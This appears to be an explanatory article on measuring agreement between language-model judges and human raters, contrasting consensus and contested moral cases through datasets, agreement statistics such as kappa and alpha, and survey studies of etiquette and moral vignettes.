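# AI–human agreement on contested moral cases compared with consensus cases

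## Consensus cases, contested cases and language-model judges

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. To find out how far a model's moral judgments match people's, researchers ask it for a verdict on a described situation and compare its answer with the verdicts people gave. They often report close agreement, but a single agreement figure means little without knowing which situations it covers, because people agree with one another more about some situations than others. Some readers nonetheless conclude from these results that models have already learned human values.

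Few people would probably defend shouting in church, one of 555 pairs that Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) made by combining 37 everyday behaviours with 15 settings in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. Declining to pay for a brother's graduate school is a harder case. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) quotes the title of a post on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole by someone who had declined and asked whether that was wrong. Some people will find it obvious that nobody owes a sibling tuition, and others will first want to know what the family did for the poster. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveys language models on whether to assist or refuse when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. It classes this as one of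 680 scenarios in which neither action is clearly preferable.

A rater is a person whose judgment of a case is recorded for comparison. A consensus case is one on which nearly all raters give the same verdict, and a contested case is one on which substantial shares take each side. The consensus score is the share of raters who gave the most common verdict. With two options, it runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity). If 24 of 32 raters call an act acceptable, the score is 0.75, and the case is neither clearly consensus nor clearly contested. Many real cases fall in this middle range, and researchers set their cutoffs at different points within it.

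### From many verdicts to one label

In the church study, Strimling and colleagues recruited 555 Americans online. Each rated 50 of the pairs from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers averaged the roughly 40 ratings for each pair. The standard errors of these averages ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. With about 40 ratings per pair, this implies that nearly everybody gave the same number on the most settled pairs, while ratings on the least settled typically lay more than three points from the average. A middling average may therefore come from raters who mostly chose the middle of the scale or from two groups with strong, opposing views.

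People who comment on r/AmItheAsshole give their verdicts as codes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists five: YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the poster, NTA clears the poster, ESH blames everyone involved, NAH blames nobody, and INFO asks for more facts. Russo and colleagues gathered 684,360 comments from the second half of 2024 and kept only the YTA and NTA verdicts. They report that these two make up 98.6% of all verdicts, but the separate shares they give, 63% NTA and 27% YTA, add up to only 90%. It is therefore unclear whether they dropped 1.4% of the votes or about 10%. The dropped votes include those of every commenter who thought both sides had a point. The final collection holds 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas, about 32 for each, and keeps the full count of YTA and NTA votes.

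Researchers usually keep only the majority label, the verdict that most raters gave. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that the majority may outvote the few people who know the subject, and that minority views drop out of the record. Keeping only the majority label also hides the difference between contested and consensus cases, because a case that split 17 to 15 looks the same as one on which all 32 raters agreed.

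### What a language-model judge does

A language-model judge is a language model used to give a verdict on a case or to choose the better of two answers. The two uses have different purposes.

Researchers mostly use model verdicts on cases to study the models themselves. Russo and colleagues told each model that it was an impartial moral evaluator, gave it a dilemma, and asked for one word, acceptable or unacceptable, followed by a reason. They gave the model each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts on it, at a setting that lets answers vary between runs. Researchers can then compare the model's usual verdict with the majority label, or compare the spread of its verdicts with the spread of the human ones, which is called distributional agreement. If 60% of raters find an act acceptable and the model calls it acceptable in 95 of 100 runs, the model matches the majority label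 but misses the human distribution by 35 percentage points. Because two judges who guess will sometimes agree, researchers also report chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. These statistics count only agreement beyond what guessing would produce.

The wording of the request also matters. Strimling and colleagues asked their models to estimate how appropriate Americans, on average, would rate behavior such as shouting in church, not to judge it themselves. A model could make accurate estimates and still give quite different verdicts when a user asks it directly.

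AI developers often send a user's question to two chatbots, or twice to the same one, and have a judge pick the better reply. They use these choices to rank systems. They also train models on choices that people made, usually through a reward model, a program that learns from those choices to score answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large collections of human choices, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters compared each pair of answers. They note that the standard procedure here, too, is to take the majority vote. Few of these questions are moral ones, but they are relevant to the comparison because they involve the same raters, the same labels and the same kind of judge, and because some of the disputes are about morals. One question in MultiPref, for example, asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one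 of the two answers declines to offer any.

### Why raters divide

Four different things can split a group of raters, and the votes look the same whichever it was.

Raters may disagree because their values conflict, and only this kind of disagreement is strictly moral. One rater holds that a child must not help to kill a parent, whatever the parent wants, while another thinks the mother's suffering and her own wish settle the matter. They may accept every fact in the description and understand the question in the same way, but still disagree because they weigh the same considerations differently.

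Raters may also disagree because the description leaves facts out. The title of the post about the brother omits whether the poster had promised the money, could afford it, or had gone through college at the parents' expense. A rater who imagines a broken promise is judging a different case from one who imagines a well-paid brother of 35. The full post gives more detail, but commenters sometimes need still more, which is why the forum has an INFO code. Short items are even more ambiguous. "Read in church", also among the 555 pairs, could mean reading a hymnal or a thriller. One more sentence of description would resolve much of this kind of disagreement, but no amount of description would do the same for the case of the dying mother.

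Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. A user in MultiPref asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Raters who disagree over that pair differ in how much they like to read. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs by hand and found that length was a cause of disagreement in 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 (a pair could have several causes). Taste also affects verdicts on conduct, especially on manners. Someone who rates chewing gum on a date a 2 may be expressing a norm, or may just dislike gum.

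Finally, a rater may have made a mistake, such as misreading, clicking the wrong box, or hurrying because the work pays by the item. When raters compare answers, one may catch a false statement that another misses. Such mistakes are not rare. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

*Why Don't You Do It Right?*, by Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, classifies the sources of disagreement over offensive language in tweets slightly differently, as sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the largest category, but it covers both values and tastes, so anyone studying moral disagreement has to separate the two.

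Very few datasets let anyone tell why raters disagreed. Many keep only the majority label, and those that keep the votes seldom record who cast them. Xu and Jurgens cite an earlier review which found that only a few of the collections with individual verdicts describe their raters at all, though more have appeared since. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes measuring how well raters agree with themselves as well as with each other. A rater who gives the same answer twice and differs from the rest probably holds a real view, while one who changes answers was more likely careless or found the item unclear. This helps identify error, but it does little when raters imagine different details, since a rater who pictures a broken promise on Monday will probably picture it again on Friday. Written reasons would help more, but few datasets include them, though Russo and colleagues did collect them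 along with the votes. A low consensus score is therefore best read as showing only that people gave different answers.

### Who decides how many contested cases a test contains

The choice of cases for a test determines how much disagreement it can register. The best-known test built for agreement is ETHICS, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced to measure whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. The team avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. They used Reddit posts only if at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% of them agreed. They had five people relabel other examples and discarded those on which fewer than four agreed. They put about 1,000 contentious cases in a separate set. This was reasonable given the aim, since a test needs right answers and agreement is one way to get them. But the main part of ETHICS could not have included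 the case of the dying mother, which appears in the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. The test is still in use, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) draws on it and gives its size as more than 130,000 scenarios.

Scherrer and colleagues chose the proportion of hard cases themselves. For the easy half of their survey, they generated 1,142 scenarios with GPT-4, removed duplicates, had three raters say whether one action was clearly preferable, and discarded the scenarios that the raters found ambiguous, which left 687. For the hard half, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had another model produce variations, reviewed 2,000 of these themselves, and kept 680. Raters therefore checked the easy cases, but the researchers relied on their own judgment to classify the hard ones. Their judgment is plausible for assisted suicide, but they were guessing how people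 would divide rather than measuring it. Some tests contain only hard cases. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes one by Yuan and colleagues that consists of 1,730 dilemmas in which both options are defensible.

Filtering also happens earlier, when datasets are prepared for release, and is easier to miss there. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues worked with the full set of individual ratings and found diverging preferences in 24% of the pairs. Anyone who tests a judge only on the public version therefore sees more agreement among raters than there was.

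The clearest illustration comes from *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025), which tested whether models judge the same dispute alike in English and in Chinese. The researchers collected 847 top-rated posts from r/AmItheAsshole and took as the human verdict the "flair", a tag that the forum's moderators attach to a post to record the community's decision. They combined "No A-holes here" (nobody is to blame) with "Not the A-hole" (the poster is not to blame). To keep the judgments clear, they removed "ambiguous or contested cases", but they give neither a cutoff nor a count of the posts they removed.

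Five models then judged the remaining posts. Two of them, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, were far more likely to excuse the poster when they read the post in Chinese. Excluding ties, the models' majority vote matched the forum's verdict on 620 of 813 posts, or 76%. It absolved the poster in 36% of the cases where the forum had found fault, and blamed the poster in 10% of the cases where the forum had not. Because the sample excluded contested posts, divided opinion among the voters can explain little of the difference between those two rates. The models were more lenient than the forum on disputes it had more or less settled. The exclusion also means that the 76% doesn't measure agreement on disputes that split the forum. Li and colleagues call their benchmark majority opinion, not moral truth.

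Russo and colleagues drew their dilemmas from the same forum but sorted them into five bands of consensus score, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, with about 324 in each. Three in five of their dilemmas therefore score below 0.8, while none in the Reddit portion of ETHICS scores below 0.95. Agreement rates on the two collections hardly measure the same thing, even for the same model.

If nine in ten test cases are consensus cases, a judge that matches people on all of them and tosses a coin on the rest will still score 95% on average. Sorting cases by consensus score and reporting agreement separately for each group, known as stratifying, shows how much of a high overall score comes from the easy cases. It also shows whether a language-model judge divides on the contested cases roughly as people do, sides with the majority, or gives one answer every time as though nobody disagreed. Russo and colleagues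 suspect that people most want advice on these contested cases.

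## How agreement scores behave when people disagree

Much of what an agreement score can show about contested cases follows from arithmetic and doesn't require running a model. Suppose a case has two possible verdicts, acceptable and unacceptable, and a share p of all raters choose acceptable. Two raters picked at random then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where the first term is the chance that both say acceptable and the second is the chance that both say unacceptable. If 95% of raters find an act acceptable, two random raters agree 90.5% of the time. If 55% do, they agree 50.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if each tossed a coin.

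A language-model judge that always gives the majority verdict does better than that. It agrees with a randomly chosen rater whenever the rater is on the larger side, which happens with probability max(p, 1 − p). This is the consensus score, which is 95% on the first case and 55% on the second. No judge can score higher, because a single verdict can match at most the larger side.

### Three judges and a thousand cases

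Suppose a test has 800 cases on which 95% of raters give the majority verdict and 200 on which 55% do. Three judges all give the majority verdict on the 800. The first also gives it on the 200, and so agrees with a random rater 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87% of the time. The second flips a coin on each of the 200 and agrees 86% of the time. The third always takes the minority side on them and agrees 85% of the time.

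These three totals alone make the judges look about equally good. All three also agree with people more often than people agree with one another, since two people picked at random agree on 82.5% of the same test. This is true even of the judge that contradicts the majority on every contested case.

The totals differ so little because the judge's choices on the 200 contested cases barely affect them. Switching from the minority side to the majority side on a group of cases raises the total by the group's share of the test times (2p − 1), here 0.2 × 0.10, or two points. If the test has only one rater's verdict per case, the gap between the first and third judges has a standard error of about 1.4 points. At p = 0.5, every judge has an expected score of 50%, so adding more cases cannot distinguish a thoughtful judge from random guessing.

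Scoring against the majority label gives the first judge 100%, the second 90% and the third 80%. It is the better measure for ranking these three, but it counts 45% of raters as mistaken on every contested case. The typical rater, who is sometimes in the minority, matches the majority label on 87% of the cases. The second judge therefore beats the typical rater by three points, even though it flips a coin on the contested cases.

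### Why a judge can seem better than people

If a share p of raters give the majority verdict on a case, a judge that always gives that verdict agrees with a random rater more often than two random raters agree with each other, by a margin of (2p − 1)(1 − p). The margin is zero on unanimous cases and even splits. It peaks at p = 0.75, where the judge agrees with a rater 75% of the time and two raters agree 62.5% of the time. The judge therefore gains most over people on cases where opinion leans clearly one way but many raters dissent. It doesn't need better moral judgment than the raters to do this, because the gain comes only from always giving the majority verdict.

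This probably explains part of a result in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025). They had 54 language models score 1,994 answers to factual questions against reference answers, and compared the scores with those of three experts per answer. The experts agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.801. Four of the models agreed with the experts more than would be expected from the experts' own spread, the best at 0.813. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable or oversimplify. The lead is small, and by the arithmetic above, even a judge that only follows the majority would have a lead of this kind.

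The same thing happens with ratings on a scale, where researchers usually report a correlation, as they often do for moral vignettes. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a language-model judge correlated with the mean of 16 expert raters well above the level at which the experts correlated with one another. It concludes that the judge tracks collective opinion more consistently than any one expert tracks another. But the mean of 16 people's ratings is much less noisy than one person's ratings, so it is easier to correlate with. If any two experts correlate at 0.4, a seventeenth expert of the same quality will correlate with the mean of the other sixteen at about 0.60. A fair comparison would correlate the judge with the experts' mean, and each expert with the mean of the rest.

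Correlation's second weakness is that it doesn't detect when a judge consistently scores too high or too low. Han and colleagues give the example of an imagined judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could still be 0.95, but its kappa would be only 0.45. Similarly, if a judge rated every act slightly worse than people do, its correlation would not fall, but it would often reach the opposite verdict on cases near the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

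### What correcting for chance does

Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement Pₒ for Pₑ, the agreement two raters would reach if each picked labels at random at their usual rates: κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so a rater who flips a coin should score near 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with any number of raters.

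The effect of correcting for chance depends on which way the cases lean. If half of the cases in each group lean towards acceptable and half towards unacceptable, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then 0.74 for the first judge, 0.72 for the coin-flipper and 0.70 for the minority-sider, compared with 0.65 for two people. The order is the same as for raw agreement, and the gaps are still small.

If all 1,000 cases lean towards acceptable, as they might in a collection of ordinary behaviour, the judge that follows the majority says acceptable every time. Its raw agreement is still 87%, but the agreement expected by chance for a judge that always gives the same answer is also 87%, so its kappa is 0. The coin-flipper's kappa is 0.31, and the minority-sider's is 0.46, the highest of the three, because its verdicts of unacceptable fall on the cases where more people share them. The kappa between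 two people is 0.23. The judges' ranking is now reversed, although they behave exactly as before.

This also happens with real data. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 60 chatbot replies that three people had each marked as understandable or not. The model's usual label matched the majority label on 97% of them, yet alpha was −0.01, because almost every reply was understandable. Randolph's kappa, a variant that assumes every label is equally likely by chance, was 0.93 on the same labels. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that the model was nearly perfect or useless, depending on the figure.

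Elangovan and colleagues also object to using these statistics for models at all. Alpha was designed to check whether a group of human raters is reliable, and it assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are mostly random. A model tends to misread the same kinds of cases from one run to the next, so high agreement among its own answers doesn't show that they are right.

### Distance between two spreads of verdicts

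One way to score distributional agreement is to measure the distance between p, the share of people who judge a case acceptable, and the share of the AI judge's runs that rate it acceptable. The distance is zero when the judge reproduces the human split exactly.

A one-sided judge that gives the majority verdict in every run has a distance of one minus the consensus score. It is off by 5 points on a case at 0.95 and by 45 points on a case at 0.55, so its error grows with human disagreement even though its behavior stays the same. If researchers sort cases by consensus score, as Russo and colleagues did with their forum dilemmas, and find that the distance between model and people grows as consensus falls, they have not yet shown that the model handles hard cases worse. They also have to show that the distance differs from one minus the consensus score. Even then, it makes little difference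 which side the judge is on near an even split, since at 0.55 a one-sided judge that always picks the minority verdict is off by 55 points rather than 45.

A judge that flips a coin on every case shows the reverse pattern. It is off by only 5 points when people split 55–45, but by 50 points when they are unanimous. Tested only on contested cases, it would seem to track divided opinion very well.

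The measures rank the judges differently. The first three rows show the judges from the example, who all follow the majority on the 800 consensus cases. The coin-flipper flips a new coin on every run.

| On the 200 contested cases | Agrees with a random rater | Matches the majority label | Kappa, cases lean both ways | Kappa, all lean one way | Average distance from human split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
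| Gives the majority verdict | 87% | 100% | 0.74 | 0 | 13 points |
| Flips a coin | 86% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.31 | 5 points |
| Takes the minority side | 85% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 15 points |
| Answers in human proportions on every case | 82.5% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0 points |
| A random person, who never changes answer | 82.5% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.23 | 17.5 points |

Unless people are unanimous, no judge can score best on both the first column and the last. A judge agrees with individuals most often by always giving the majority verdict, but it can match the spread of verdicts only by sometimes giving the minority one, which most people don't share. Which is better depends on the judge's job. A judge that stands in for a population, say in a simulated survey, should match the spread. It is much less clear that someone asking for advice about a dying parent should get an answer drawn at random in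 proportion to public opinion.

The last row of the table should also temper complaints that models are one-sided, because people are one-sided too. On average, a person who always gives the same answer to a case is further from the human split than the judge that always follows the majority.

Small samples add further error. Suppose a judge reproduces the human split perfectly, and researchers compare 32 of its verdicts with 32 human ones, roughly the number per dilemma in Russo and colleagues' collection. The share choosing a given verdict will still differ by chance between the two samples, by about 10 percentage points on average if the case is evenly divided and by about 4 if 95% of people agree. This error also grows with disagreement, so even a flawless judge would seem to do worse on contested cases.

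Few datasets have even 32 verdicts per case. Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure for datasets with about three. They sort the items into bins by median human rating or most common human label. Within each bin, they pool the human labels, pool the model's labels for the same items, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two pools. This is a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. The final score is the weighted average over the bins. The method uses every label and does not require a single right answer for each item.

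Pooling can hide a great deal. In the thousand cases that all lean towards acceptable, 87% of human verdicts are acceptable. A judge could call 130 of the consensus cases unacceptable, though nearly everybody accepts those acts, and call everything else acceptable. It would match the pooled split exactly and get a perfect score of zero. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend also reporting agreement separately by level of human certainty, which would catch it.

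### What stratifying showed on other kinds of data

Their own stratified results show these effects most fully on real labels, though the items are not moral ones. In the largest sets, SNLI and MNLI, raters read a premise and a hypothesis and choose entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral (the premise doesn't settle it). Each set has about 10,000 items, with five human labels per item. The other main sets are SummEval, 1,600 news summaries that three experts each rated from 1 to 5, and a small part of MT-Bench, in which people chose between two chatbots' answers.

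On the inference items, Elangovan and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 20 labels per item from each, at a setting that lets answers vary, and took the most common as the model's label. They reused prompts from earlier work and made no attempt to tune them, since they wanted to study the effect of human uncertainty and not to rank models. Then they grouped the items by consensus score. These are the alphas for Sonnet on one half of MNLI:

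| Raters who gave the most common label | Share of items | Raters with one another | Sonnet's runs with one another | Raters' majority with Sonnet's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

In the bottom row, Sonnet's agreement with people is 0.72 and their agreement with one another is 0.70, but the rows above show a different pattern. Sonnet's agreement with the majority fell from 0.83 on the unanimous items to 0.37 on the most disputed. Compared with the raters' agreement with one another, though, Sonnet did worst on the unanimous items, where it fell 0.17 short, and best on the disputed ones, where the raters hardly agreed at all. The pattern was the same on SNLI, with a larger shortfall of 0.31 on unanimous items. Elangovan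 and colleagues conclude that noisy labels largely explain the apparent match between models and the human majority, because a judge that really tracked the majority would have no shortfall where everybody agrees.

The shortfall on unanimous items is real evidence that the model's judgments differ from people's. In one example, the premise is "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages" and the hypothesis is "The men are fighting outside a deli." All five raters labeled this a contradiction, and Llama 3.1 8B labeled it neutral every time. The neutral label may reflect the possibility that men are fighting somewhere else, which is logically defensible, but none of the five raters read the pair that way.

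The other half of their argument needs more care because they sorted the items by how far the raters agreed, which makes the raters' alpha 1.00 in the first group and necessarily low in the last. The 0.37 isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgment either, since five raters are too few to reliably establish the majority view on a disputed item. If 60% of the population favours one of an item's two options and five raters split three to two, the three will be on the population's side only 60% of the time. A judge that knew the population's favourite perfectly would therefore match the majority label on only 60% of such splits. Sonnet matched it on 61% of the most disputed MNLI items, which allow three labels. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a low score on contested items may come from an unstable label as much as from the model.

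The table shows that Sonnet's answers were about as consistent on disputed items as on settled ones. Its 20 runs agreed with one another at 0.93 on items where people agreed at 0.04.

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller with no ability, to separate the effect of noisy labels from anything models do. In the simplest version, they made up 200 items with two simulated human labels each, had a program pick a third label at random, and varied the share of items on which the two humans agreed. When disagreement was common, the random labeller seemed to agree with the humans better than they agreed with each other. As the share of agreed items rose, its agreement scores fell well below theirs.

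When two people give different verdicts on a yes-or-no question, any third verdict must match one of them. A random labeller agrees with each person on half of the items on average, however often the two people disagree. If they disagree on more than half of the items, the random labeller therefore agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

A random labeller's expected agreement with newly drawn raters is p² + (1 − p)², which cannot fall below one half. Agreement falls below one half here because the same two labels are used both to identify an item as disputed and to measure agreement on it. When three raters split two to one, only one pair in three agrees, and when five split three to two, four pairs in ten do. Sorting cases with one half of the raters and measuring agreement with the other half would remove most of the effect, though few datasets have enough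 raters for that. The problem is small with Russo and colleagues' 32 or so verdicts per dilemma, because raters who split 16 to 16 agree in 48% of pairs instead of 50%.

The choice of reference can also change which judge ranks first. On the 19% of SummEval summaries whose relevance the experts disputed most, Mistral's ratings correlated best with the median expert rating, at 0.42, compared with 0.36 for Sonnet's. When Elangovan and colleagues used one expert's ratings instead of the median, all the correlations fell sharply and Sonnet ranked first with 0.22.

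The data closest to morals in *Beyond Correlation* are in an appendix on DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by 100 to 150 people. The raters were unanimous on none of them. Llama 3 70B matched the majority on only 39% of the conversations, with an alpha of −0.25. The match was 34% on conversations where at least 80% of raters agreed and 43% on those where fewer than 60% did, so a judge's agreement with people does not always rise with consensus. An alpha that far below zero means the model opposed the raters more often than chance would produce, so it may have interpreted the question or the labels differently from them. Elangovan and colleagues say only that the result needs much deeper investigation.

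The arithmetic applies to any subject, including moral verdicts. But the gaps were measured on sentence inference and summaries, using 2024 models with untuned prompts, so their sizes would probably be different for a current model judging whether someone is obliged to pay a sibling's tuition.

### A test that the majority-follower always wins

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can justifiably replace human raters. The test compares the model with each rater in turn. On each case, the model and the rater each get a score equal to the share of the other raters who gave the same verdict. The model's advantage probability is the share of cases on which it scores at least as high as the rater, and the rater's is calculated the same way. The model beats the rater if its advantage probability is significantly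 greater than the rater's minus ε, an allowance for the model's lower cost. The paper suggests an ε of 0.1 when the raters are casual online workers and 0.2 when they are experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

The paper then proves that the best possible judge under this scoring is one that predicts the majority vote on every case. Such a judge achieves an average advantage probability of 1, the maximum. If the absent rater voted with the majority, the judge and the rater gave the same verdict and tie, which counts as a success for the judge. If the absent rater was in the minority, the whole majority is still among the remaining raters, so the judge matches more of them than the absent rater does. For example, if five raters split three to two and one of the two is left out, the judge matches three of the remaining four raters and the absent rater matches one.

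A perfect judge by this standard would therefore never give the view of those two raters. When ratings are on a scale and the test scores judges by squared error, the theorem implies that the best judge predicts the mean. If half of the raters gave an act a 1 and the other half gave it an 8, the best judge would answer 4.5, a rating that none of them gave.

In the running example, both imperfect judges pass the test when all cases are included, assuming a large pool of raters and enough cases to make sampling error negligible. The coin-flipper has an advantage probability of 0.945 against the raters' 0.915, so it passes without an allowance. The minority-sider has 0.89 against 0.96, so it passes only with the 0.1 allowance for online workers. On the 200 contested cases alone, the minority-sider has 0.45 against 1 and fails even with the allowance. The coin-flipper has 0.725 against 0.775,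 so it still passes with the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. When one label dominates, a judge that always gives that label will pass, because most comparisons end in ties. Something close to this happened in their own results, where human ratings of summary consistency in SummEval were 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, which also gave mostly fives, had an advantage probability of 0.87 on consistency, while the other models had around 0.45. Yet Mistral's ratings across all of SummEval had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings. A judge that cleared every poster on a forum where most posters are cleared would benefit in the same way. Calderon and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to cases with rarer majority labels.

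They also say that disagreement in subjective tasks can be a feature of the data, and suggest giving extra weight to minority raters or to more important labels, such as hate speech. These options are sensible, but someone has to choose the weights, and for a moral dilemma, deciding whose dissent should count more is itself a moral judgment.

The choice of measure can also change which model a developer uses as a judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text from the Civil Comments dataset. The judge selected by the usual checks against a single label performed 34% worse than the one selected when the researchers allowed for the possibility of more than one reasonable rating.

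Guerdan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how researchers collect verdicts. When the only options are yes and no, a rater who finds both reasonable still has to pick one. The 55% in the example could be people who are sure the act is acceptable, with the other 45% sure it isn't. It could also come from a group of people who could go either way and happened to choose "acceptable" slightly more often. Every formula above gives the same result in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, so that a person torn over the dying mother's request could mark both.

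## Survey evidence from ratings of etiquette and moral vignettes

Much of the evidence that language models agree with people comes from surveys in which people rate short descriptions of behavior on a scale. Researchers then have a model rate the same descriptions and compare its ratings with the human averages. Few of these studies sort the descriptions by how much the raters disagreed, but several publish enough detail to show which descriptions the models rate differently from people.

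### Everyday behavior

The 555 pairs of behaviors and settings in the church study extend a method that Price and Bouffard introduced in 1974. The behaviors range from drinking water to fighting, and the settings include a bus, a job interview and one's own room. In May 2025, Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, about each pair five times and averaged the answers. The prompt asked the model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the pair from 0 to 9, and to estimate their average to two decimal places. The estimates accounted for 89% of the variation among the human averages (R² = 0.89, a correlation of 0.94). In August the team repeated the test with three newer models, and R² ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5.

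They also compared the models with individual raters by calculating how far each rater's and each model's ratings lay, on average, from the group averages. Raters could answer only in whole numbers, so the last column gives the comparison after rounding the models' estimates.

| Model | Average miss (0–9 scale) | Raters it beat | Raters it beat, rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
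| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had a higher R² than GPT-4.5 but a larger average error. Its ratings captured the relative differences between pairs more accurately but were further from the right level on the scale, which correlation does not measure.

The 555 people gave their own ratings and weren't trying to estimate an average, so these percentiles don't show that GPT-4.5 judges manners better than they do. Someone who hates gum may rate chewing it on a date a 2 while knowing that most people would say 6. Her rating counts here as a four-point error, but she would have answered 6 if the survey had asked her to guess the average.

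Personal taste therefore adds to the raters' misses but not to the model's. With about 40 ratings per pair and a median standard error of 0.32, the ratings of a typical pair had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If they were roughly bell-shaped, the average rater was about 1.6 points from the group average, more than twice GPT-4.5's average miss. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair, because a rating of appropriateness describes what the rater thinks the shared norm is more than it expresses a preference. That is plausible for shouting in church, but if it were true of every pair, a spread of 2 points would mean that people know their own norms quite badly. It seems more likely that some of the spread is taste. The researchers accept that a future study could ask people, like the model, to predict the average.

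The comparison also favors the model most where people disagree most. When all raters give a pair the same rating, each of them matches the average exactly, but when they split into two groups, a model that answers in between can be closer to the average than any of them.

GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 and the model rated 3.02. This looks like a quirk of one model, since the three later models were all within 1.2 points of the human rating. Its next largest error was on reading in church, which people rated 6.43 and GPT-4.5 rated 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4 was also too low, by 4.1 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.5, while GPT-5 was too high by 1.6. The researchers suggest that raters pictured a congregation reading hymns or scripture, while the models treated reading as a solitary and possibly disruptive activity. Claude Sonnet 4 had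 an even larger error on reading in class, which people rated 7.9 and it rated about 2.

Those three pairs have high human averages, but the other seven of GPT-4.5's ten largest misses have averages between 4.0 and 5.4, near the middle of the scale. GPT-4.5 predicted averages above 7.3 for six of them and 1.3 for the seventh, mumbling at the movies. For example, it predicted that Americans would approve of running at a football game, but they were lukewarm or divided. Ten pairs are less than 2% of the total, and Strimling and colleagues don't report accuracy by how far raters disagreed, so this doesn't establish how well GPT-4.5 does in the middle of the scale generally. But the studies of moral vignettes show the same pattern of firm answers where the human average is middling. The models Strimling and colleagues tested also tended to err in the same direction on the same pairs, with correlations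 between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so checking one model against another would often miss the mistake.

### The 0.95 correlation on moral vignettes

A moral vignette is a brief description of something a person did, which raters score from very immoral to very moral. They judge one act at a time rather than choosing between two wrongs, as they would in a dilemma. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 vignettes from five published papers, after giving it 16 others as examples. The acts included being rude to a server, stealing a parking space, and rescuing someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. In the one collection where the team could separate raters by age and gender, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for each group. The team also ran checks to rule out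 that the model had memorized the vignettes.

Dillion and colleagues were more cautious about the result than many people who cite it. They called it one anecdote and said that a model can stand in for only a single participant, since it tends to collapse many people's views into one. They also reported that GPT-3.5, unlike people, did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and that it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They suggest that both cases involve competing intuitions, with team loyalty set against good sportsmanship in the first and the wrong of killing against the duty to protect comrades and country in the second.

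The coaches fit a wider pattern. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models from several companies with the average human ratings for one of the five collections, whose vignettes cover types of wrong such as harm, unfairness and disloyalty. The models ranked the types roughly as people did, but they rated disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity less severely, and harm, unfairness and restrictions of liberty more severely. The largest difference was on disloyalty. A correlation across all the vignettes would still be high, because these differences are small compared with the gap between the ratings of a rescue and an assault.

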